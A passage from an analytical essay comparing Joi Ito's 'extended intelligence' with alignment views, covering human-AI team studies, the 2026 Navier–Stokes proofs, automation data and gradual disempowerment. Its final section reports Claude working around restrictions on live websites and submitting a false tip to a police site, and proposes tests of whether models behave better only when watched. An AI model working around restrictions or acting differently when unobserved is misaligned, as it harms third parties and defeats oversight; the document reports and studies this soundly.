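Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, thinks developers can build a very capable AI without goals. In a 2025 paper, he and his colleagues proposed a "Scientist AI" with two parts, one that produces theories to explain data and one that uses them to answer questions. The output of both would include estimates of uncertainty. Such a system could help scientists. It could also guard against AI agents by estimating the probability that a proposed action will cause harm and blocking the action if the risk is too high. Like extended intelligence, this leaves the choice of aims to people, but Bengio wants safety to come from how the system works rather than from its place in a community. The proposal's weak point is that anyone can ask a question-answering system what to do next and carry out the answer automatically, which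 turns the system into an agent.

Anthony Aguirre, a physicist who heads the Future of Life Institute, comes closest to the council's conclusions. In *Keep the Future Human* (2025) he argued that the danger comes from systems that combine high intelligence, high generality and high autonomy. He wants developers to build powerful tools that lack at least one of the three, so that they extend people's abilities without replacing them. Ito wanted to begin by changing the culture, whereas Aguirre wants legal limits on the computation used for a model, including a limit of about 10²⁷ operations for training, and strict liability for developers of systems that combine all three properties. Aguirre's approach answers Gwern better, because a change of culture leaves the competitive pressure in place, while a law that every developer must obey could remove it. However, it would be difficult to get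 rival countries to adopt and enforce such a law.

### Replies in the Journal of Design and Science

Critics of technology answered Ito by name, mostly at his invitation. He had planned the manifesto as the first phase of an open publishing project with MIT Press, and the *Journal of Design and Science* followed it with an essay competition. In *JoDS Issue 3*, its announcement of the issue on the theme, the MIT Media Lab asked whether AI's promise might lie in augmentation rather than in a contest between humans and machines. The competition's winners shared Ito's dislike of singularity thinking but doubted that his remedy was the right one.

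Sasha Costanza-Chock, a scholar of media and design then at MIT, opened *Design Justice, A.I., and Escape from the Matrix of Domination* with their experience at an airport in Detroit in June 2017. The operator of a body scanner had to select "male" or "female" for each passenger. Costanza-Chock is nonbinary and trans, and their body differs from the scanner's statistical model of either sex, so either choice would have set off an alert. The screen marked their groin in yellow, and an officer searched them. Costanza-Chock wrote that the danger is less likely to be one spectacular singularity than "a thousand daily interactions" with systems of this kind.

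Ito had blamed the pursuit of profit and efficiency. Costanza-Chock agreed but thought this too narrow, because capitalism works together with racism and sexism. Costanza-Chock drew on the legal scholar Kimberlé Crenshaw, who had studied a lawsuit by Black women against General Motors. The court found no discrimination against women, since the company hired white women, and too little evidence of discrimination against Black people in general. An audit of an AI system can fail in the same way if it checks for bias by race and by sex only separately. Joy Buolamwini's work at the Media Lab showed that this happens in practice. In a 2018 study, she and Timnit Gebru found that commercial programs for guessing a person's sex from a photograph were wrong for up to 34.7 per cent of darker-skinned women and at most 0.8 per cent of lighter-skinned men.

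Auditing smaller groups has a practical limit, because five yes-or-no traits already make 32 groups and the smallest may contain too few people to measure. That is one reason to involve people directly, as Ito wanted. Costanza-Chock found Ito's participant design close to the principles of the Design Justice Network, which 30 designers and organisers first drew up in 2015. Those principles go further than Ito did, requiring that communities lead and control the outcome and giving more weight to a design's effects than to its designer's intentions.

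Lewis, Arista and colleagues (2018), in *Making Kin with the Machines*, objected that the manifesto still put humans at the centre. They pointed to Ito's praise for AI guidelines built around human wellbeing and called his extended intelligence "doggedly narrow". Drawing on Hawaiian, Cree and Lakota thought, they proposed a wider circle of relationships that included machines as kin, not as tools or slaves. Their criticism applies more to the manifesto than to Ito's first essay, whose network included bits, atoms, cells and circuits. It also applies to the council, which put human flourishing first but added the environment.

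The essay does not present this kinship as settled. Archer Pechawis, who wrote the Cree part, raised the idea at a dinner party of mostly Native friends, and most of them opposed it, some vehemently. One later wrote that AI was already an exploitative, capitalist technology. Keith Goulet, a keeper of the Cree language, said he would accept an AI as a relative "with a proviso", adding that he would treat a baby giraffe differently from his baby grandchild. Pechawis feared "anonymous hyper-intelligences working for governments and corporations" that would repeat their creators' mistakes with greater consequences. He was not worried about rogue machines. An alignment writer would reply that a machine has to be controllable before anyone can give it better values, but that would not answer Pechawis's worry that the wrong people might have full control of it.

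Other readers liked the manifesto but objected to its vocabulary. Markus Peschl, in *Towards a culture of flourishing* (2020), welcomed its turn from solving problems to regulating growth. Downes, a Canadian writer on online learning, also agreed with Ito but preferred "networks" to "systems", because a system seems to have a direction and a built-in goal. The artist Gary Zhexi Zhang was suspicious of networks as well. His *Systems Seduction*, one of the winning essays, examined the appeal of thinking about society as a decentralised system. *The aesthetics of decentralisation*, a blog post on the essay, quotes him on social media and the sharing economy, where millions of people produce the value but centralised companies keep control of it. Zhang thought services run for the common good were easy to imagine but would need governance, by nationalisation or other means, because "the network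 is not identical to the commons". Ito had not addressed who should own a network, though he had said that one could go badly wrong.

Ito was to edit a book, *Resisting Reduction*, containing the manifesto and the essays. Booksellers listed it for September 2019 and later for February 2020, with nine responses. In 2021 MIT Press instead published *Against Reduction*, with seven of them, an introduction by the robot ethicist Kate Darling and no manifesto. Nicky Case, Kat Holmes and Molly McCue were also no longer listed as contributors. Case had written about "centaurs", teams of a person and an AI, so the book lost the essay most favourable to augmentation. The front matter gives no reason for the changes. Ito's resignation from MIT in September 2019 is the obvious explanation for his absence, but it does not explain the others. The publisher also softened the original message in its description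 of *Against Reduction*, saying that "we need not always resist reduction" because simplifying often helps people understand things.

### Money and politics

Rodrigo Ochigame, who had worked on AI ethics in Ito's group at the Media Lab, made a harsher charge in *The Invention of "Ethical AI"* (2019), an article for the Intercept. Ochigame argued that technology companies funded academic work on ethics, including the Media Lab's, because it directed attention to policies they could accept. The article described three possible policies. Governments could leave ethics to voluntary principles, pass mild laws calling for technical adjustments, or restrict or ban some uses of AI. Technology companies supported the first two and opposed the third.

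Ochigame criticized the lab's wider work on AI ethics, not extended intelligence in particular, but a company can easily accept a manifesto that asks for humility and a change of culture. Still, funding does not make an argument false, and the lab's research sometimes hurt the industry. Buolamwini's findings helped persuade large companies to stop or suspend sales of facial recognition to the police in 2020. The council had also asked a regulator to strengthen children's control over their data, though most of its proposals were voluntary.

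In his Boston Review essay *The AI We Deserve* (2024), the critic Evgeny Morozov examined the augmentation tradition itself, though he did not discuss the council. His main example was Terry Winograd, a Stanford computer scientist who in the 1980s gave up trying to imitate human intelligence and set out to amplify it. With Fernando Flores, Winograd built the Coordinator, a program in which office workers labelled each message as a request, a promise or an order so that the software could track it. Critics said that it mostly helped managers. Morozov's deeper complaint was that the Coordinator, like AI, was still based on the idea that intelligence is the efficient pursuit of a goal somebody has already set.

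Morozov preferred an idea from Hans Otto Storm, an engineer and novelist. Storm imagined a Stone Age man walking with no purpose until he notices a stone that would make a good spearhead. The man gets the idea for his project from the stone, and if the spear goes wrong, he can find another use for it. Morozov traced this idea to the Media Lab, whose founder Nicholas Negroponte had cited Storm in 1970. By his account, the lab's playfulness became a selling point for gadgets because nobody attached it to a political programme. He looked instead to Chile under Salvador Allende, where Flores commissioned a computer system, Cybersyn, to help workers manage the industries they now owned.

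The complaint about goals applies less to Ito than to Winograd, because Ito asked people to question their goals and put flourishing above efficiency. The complaint about politics is harder for him to answer, but Morozov's examples do not show that politics works better, since a coup ended Allende's government in 1973. Schneier and Sanders (2024), in *Trust Issues*, agreed with Morozov that AI's military origins did not permanently spoil it, and argued that the problem is the closed corporate ecosystem around it. The Ideas Letter's *A Real Political Economy of Technology* criticises Morozov for preferring open-ended experiment to purposes that people set together.

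Winograd (2025) argued in *What's up with AI*, a talk at the Topos Institute, that describing AI as saviour or apocalypse distracts people from existing problems such as surveillance, inequality and the loss of trust in institutions. MIRI had answered this criticism in 2017. It thought that attention to one danger would probably attract attention to related ones, and that harder problems need an earlier start. Neither side offered much evidence about whether attention to one danger increases or reduces attention to others.

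Audrey Tang, who had discussed extended intelligence with Uhl in 2019, has since given the most practical answer to Morozov. In a talk in May, Tang (2026) compared AI companies to oil rigs, saying they extract people's writing and culture and refine them into systems that could improve themselves and leave everyone behind. A political party in Japan, Team Mirai, already represents Tang's alternative, "civic AI". The engineer Takahiro Anno started the party after losing the 2024 election for governor of Tokyo, and then won a seat in the upper house. The party has since won 11 seats in the lower house.

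## Where the views part, and what the evidence shows

Ito and the alignment writers disagree partly about what people should value, which no experiment will settle. But they also made predictions about how well people and machines perform together, whether people will stay involved in the work, and what makes an AI system dangerous. By late 2026 there was evidence on all three, though much of it was indirect.

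### People with machines against machines alone

In his 2016 essay, Ito wrote that teams of people and computers "dominate" both the best chess computers and the strongest human players. If that holds generally, people will remain useful members of the network however good the machines get. Bostrom's argument implies that the teams' advantage is temporary, as Licklider also expected.

Ito cited a news report from 2007, so his evidence was already old. The best-known results came from "freestyle" tournaments, which were open to any combination of people and computers. According to *The Rise and Fall*, a history of this kind of chess, there were eight between 2005 and 2008, with €132,000 in prizes. Grandmasters with supercomputers played against amateurs with laptops and against engines (chess programs) running alone. Two American amateurs with three ordinary computers won the first tournament.

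Engines then became much stronger. In 2018 DeepMind reported that AlphaZero, which had learned chess by playing against itself, won 155 and lost six of 1,000 games against Stockfish, a leading engine. A person who overrules an engine of that strength is more likely to introduce a mistake than to correct one. In correspondence chess, where players have days to think and may consult engines, nearly all top-level games end in draws. A fair test would match an engine against a team using the same engine on the same hardware. If 95 per cent of games were draws, the test would need about 500 games to distinguish a team that scores 51 per cent from one that adds nothing to the engine's play.

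Researchers have also tested combinations of people and AI on many tasks other than chess. In *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured people alone, an AI system alone and the two together. On average, the combinations beat people alone by 0.64 standard deviations but fell 0.23 short of whichever was better alone. Compared with the better of the two, they did worse by 0.27 on decisions, where participants chose from a fixed set of options, and better by 0.19 on tasks that involved creating something. The figure for creation tasks comes from only 34 results, too few to rule out a true average of zero.

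Whether people or the AI were better to begin with mattered even more. In one set of experiments, the AI was right 73 per cent of the time both at classifying pictures of birds and at spotting fake hotel reviews. People scored 81 per cent on the birds alone and 90 with the AI's help. On the reviews they scored 55 per cent alone and 69 with help, so the AI would have done better without them. Vaccaro and colleagues suggested that people who are good at a task also know when to ignore the AI. Across all the experiments, combinations gained 0.46 where people were better alone and lost 0.54 where the AI was better alone. This weakens Ito's chess example, because as AI improves, it becomes better than people at more tasks.

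Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, repeated the analysis for generative AI, with 1,955 results from 420 papers. Combinations of people and AI again beat people alone, by 0.53. Only 171 of the results came from experiments that also tested the AI alone, and in these the combinations fell 0.35 short of whichever did better alone, the people or the AI, or 0.20 short without the outliers. The margins of error overlap with those of 2024, so the combinations may not be getting worse, but they still fall short even with better models. Peer review takes time, so many of the experiments used models well behind those of late 2026.

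These averages are not enough reason to give up on teams. First, the better performer in the comparison was identified after the results were in, but a hospital has to choose beforehand. Second, in more than 95 per cent of the systems in the 2024 analysis, a person saw the AI's advice and then made the final decision, and only three experiments divided the task in advance. Teams that divided the work did better in the 2026 data, although the researchers who chose that arrangement may also have chosen tasks that suited it.

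Practice may help too. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025) re-analysed the 74 papers behind the 2024 result and found that teams tended to do better when participants learned whether their answers had been right. The AI's explanations were associated with gains when participants got this feedback and with losses when they did not. Tong (2026), in *From Augmentation to Symbiosis*, argues that gains last when the AI becomes part of a person's own thinking, much as Otto's notebook did. Short experiments can't test this hypothesis about long-term use.

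### The Navier–Stokes proofs

In the autumn of 2026, AI systems under different degrees of human direction solved versions of the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the best known in mathematics. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move, and mathematicians had wanted to know for about 90 years whether a smooth flow can "blow up", meaning its speed becomes infinite within a finite time. The Clay Mathematics Institute offers $1 million for an answer, and its official wording allows a blowup proof in which a smooth outside force acts on the fluid.

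On 8 September OpenAI published such a proof. According to OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), about 10,000 AI agents found it roughly 88 hours after the first agents started, and another model took 17 hours to translate it into Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. The agents exchanged 2.7 million messages on the problem. Live Science's *'Why would you ruin your career?'* reported the company's estimate that a similar effort would have cost a customer $15 million.

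The agents worked out the mathematics, but people managed them. OpenAI's staff chose the problems and gave different groups of agents different versions of the question. When about 100 agents solved a related problem about the Euler equations, which describe fluids without friction, the staff moved agents from other problems and gave them that solution. They also used Codex, a coding tool, to collect each group's most useful ideas and pass them to the others.

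Both this effort and a rival one also depended on the work of two mathematicians in Madrid, Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* explains that they build an infinite series of layers, each a well-behaved solution, and combine them into a solution that blows up. In their construction, the combined force was not smooth, even though the force on each layer was. The AI-assisted teams found ways to keep the combined force smooth.

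The rival effort was by Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge, who works at Anthropic but collaborated with Buckmaster privately. On 20 November they released a proof of blowup with no outside force. According to Tao (2026), in *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, they computed an approximate solution that repeats its own shape at ever smaller scales, then proved that an exact solution lies close to it. Faisal (2026), in *AI Helped Claim the 'Real' Navier-Stokes Proof*, reported that the paper is 79 pages long, that its Lean version has roughly 600,000 lines, and that the two men used Claude throughout.

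The human-machine team's result doesn't show that its approach was better, even though many mathematicians regard the version without a force as the real problem. Howlett reported in *Did OpenAI solve the wrong Navier-Stokes problem?* that OpenAI's proof seems eligible for the prize only through a disputed loophole. But the two efforts differed in almost every other way too, including their models, methods and amounts of computing, and Buckmaster and Alpöge finished ten weeks later, knowing what OpenAI had achieved. Both efforts involved experts, and nobody repeated either one without them. The closest thing to a shared task was the Euler problem without a force, which OpenAI's agents solved in about 50 hours in September. Buckmaster, Alpöge and Matei Coiculescu published their proof in November.

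The two sides also dispute how separate the efforts were. OpenAI started work on 1 September after hearing a rumour that it later connected with Buckmaster and Alpöge. Buckmaster had been putting drafts into Codex, and said in a public statement quoted by Live Science that he got no answer when he asked whether OpenAI had trained its model on them. OpenAI denied that its researchers or agents had seen the work. It thought it unlikely that anonymised data from the pair's use of its products had helped improve its models, but said it could not rule this out. If the drafts did help, the models' result was partly the rival team's work. Buckmaster also alleged that Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI wanted Alpöge's name left off a paper. Bubeck denied trying to take away anyone's credit and apologised for one remark, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI's Bubeck denies trying to cut Anthropic mathematician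 from credit*.

Ito could fairly describe all this as distributed intelligence, with ideas passing from Madrid through papers, models and company staff. But that description would fit equally well if people's role shrank to choosing the problem, so we can't infer from it whether they will still be needed.

The answer also depends on what counts as performing well. Mathematicians told NPR that OpenAI's solution had taught them little (Brumfiel, 2026, *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)*). Tao ranked the November results by how well people had understood them. The Euler proof is readable, the Navier–Stokes paper still needs proper writing up, and Alpöge's proof of the generalized Riemann hypothesis, generated by an internal AI model, exists only as an enormous Lean file. People may remain better than AI at explaining results for some time after AI has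 become better at finding them.

Researchers could settle the question by giving two groups the same model, computing budget and preselected list of problems, with experts in only one group. They would need to count the problems solved and test how well other mathematicians understood the solutions. If the experts stopped improving both scores as models got stronger, Ito's chess claim would have failed in mathematics too.

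### From assisting to acting alone

Gwern predicted that competition would push people out of the process because they slow it down. Weyl and the council's members expect systems that keep people involved to work better. Data on AI use can show whether people are becoming more or less involved, though not always why.

Anthropic's Economic Index, which classifies samples of conversations with Claude, distinguishes automation, where a user hands over a task, from augmentation, where the user and the model work on it together. In the September 2025 edition, the share of conversations in which users gave an instruction and let Claude complete the task had risen from 27 to 39 per cent in about eight months. In the January 2026 edition, augmentation was slightly ahead again, at 52 per cent of conversations. Businesses that connect Claude to their own software delegate much more, and 77 per cent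 of their use in the September edition was automation. This fits Gwern's prediction, since businesses face the most competition. But they may also use that connection mainly for work that was easy to automate, and the index does not record whether anyone checks the output.

Agents can also work for longer before they need help. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, times skilled people on software tasks to find how long a task can be before a model's success rate falls to half. In March 2025 it reported that this length had doubled about every seven months since 2019 and had reached about an hour. At that rate it would reach about eight hours by late 2026, and progress since 2024 had looked faster. OpenAI's 88 hours are not comparable because they measure how long thousands of agents ran, while METR's figures measure how long the work would take a person. Because models fail half of the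 tasks at the length METR reports, people still have plenty to check, at least where a failure is expensive.

Some designers reject the choice between assistance and autonomy. Tong describes the work of the computer scientist Ben Shneiderman, who treats automation and human control as separate scales and wants systems to score high on both. A digital camera, for example, automatically measures the light and steadies the image while the photographer decides what the picture will be. This works well when the user cares about the details of the result. A company that only wants its invoices paid has less reason to keep control.

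Ito's own use of AI in 2026 fits both descriptions. *obsidian-net*, a post on his blog under the name of his AI agent, jibot, explains how the agent maintains his personal wiki of about 4,300 linked files. Ito began the wiki in 2020, and for about four years a person wrote or edited every page. Now a bookmark saved on his phone becomes a classified and linked page. The agent summarises meetings, connects the people mentioned to their contact cards, and goes through books chapter by chapter, flagging contradictions for review. It also has its own computer, email address and phone number, answers people in several Slack workspaces, and adds information from those conversations to the files.

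According to the post, Ito "remains the editorial authority" and approves or rejects proposed improvements to the system. By that account, this is extended intelligence much as he imagined it, with a person supplying judgement and a machine extending his memory. Someone who agrees with Gwern would point out that the machine has taken over most of the writing and some of the correspondence in a few years, and that Ito allowed this for convenience, without pressure from a competitor. The post doesn't say how many of the agent's changes Ito reads or how many he rejects, which would help decide between these views.

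The researchers who study human-AI teams have moved in the same direction. In 2024 they collected evidence by conventional methods, but for *AutoAnalysis* they had AI agents screen the papers, read them and extract the numbers. The researchers checked samples of 30 papers at each step, and a second AI agent checked others. They used agents because studies now appear faster than people can review them, a pressure similar to the one Gwern described.

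A better test would follow competing firms over several years and record which decisions a person still approves. Gwern's prediction would fail if firms held their market share while keeping meaningful human approval that no law required. It would succeed if human approval remained only as a formality or where regulators required it.

### Danger inside a connected system

Ito and the council hoped that people could make AI safer by designing it as a responsible part of a larger system. Alignment writers usually worry about a capable machine's aims, and a machine with harmful aims would keep them whatever system it was part of. In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Jan Kulveit, a researcher at Charles University in Prague, and his co-authors described a danger that does not depend on any machine seeking power.

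They argued that economies, governments and cultures serve people partly because they need them. Companies need workers and customers, governments need taxpayers and soldiers, and a culture needs people to create it and pass it on. As AI takes over these roles, institutions lose a reason to respond to human wishes, even if voting and property rights remain. Similarly, a government that can live on oil revenue depends less on taxes and often listens less to its citizens. A loss of human influence in one area can spread to others, for instance when companies that no longer need many workers use their wealth to shape the law. This doesn't require an AI system to seize control, and each decision to replace a person may look sensible to whoever makes it.

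One objection is that people with obedient and capable AI would foresee their loss of influence and use the same AI to prevent it. Kulveit and his co-authors think that may not be enough, because a firm or country that holds back alone can lose to those that do not. People could also keep their influence by owning the machines, but only if ownership were widely spread and the law kept protecting owners who contribute little else.

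The argument supports Ito's description of corporations as powerful systems that drift from their purposes. It also weakens the hope he drew from thinking in networks, because in this account people lose their influence through ordinary connections among firms, governments and machines. Participation protects people only while somebody needs it or a rule guarantees it. Rendtorff-Smith had already pointed to this problem in the council's own report by asking, "an extension of whom?"

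On 9 October 2026, Anthropic published more direct evidence about machines' behaviour in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*. Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, including some run by US government agencies. In most cases it had worked around a restriction instead of stopping. Fortune reported that in July the model Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. The site marked the tip as spam, but Anthropic took two months to detect and report it, a delay the police called "unacceptable". Anthropic considered the overall impact minimal and suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

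Alignment writers can point out that the models kept pursuing a task past a barrier, which is behaviour they expect to become dangerous as abilities grow. The incidents do not show that Claude has lasting aims of its own, since a model trained only to finish tasks might do the same. Someone on Ito's side can reply that the arrangement was at fault, because Anthropic connected test systems to the live internet and news of the mistake was slow to pass between the people affected and the people responsible. Both accounts can be true, but Anthropic's remedy does not fit the second well. It made the tests safer by cutting a connection, whereas Weyl had argued that separating AI systems from people makes them more dangerous.

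An experiment could separate the two explanations by giving one model the same tasks while varying who can see its actions, how quickly people can correct it and whether it can ask for help. If the model worked around fewer restrictions when people were closely involved, including in trials where it had reason to think nobody was watching, the design of the wider system would be achieving much of what Ito hoped. If it behaved better only when watched, the problem would lie in the model. Neither result would rule out gradual disempowerment, which could happen even if models never broke a rule. To detect that, researchers would have to track over many years whether governments and companies still change their decisions when the people affected object.
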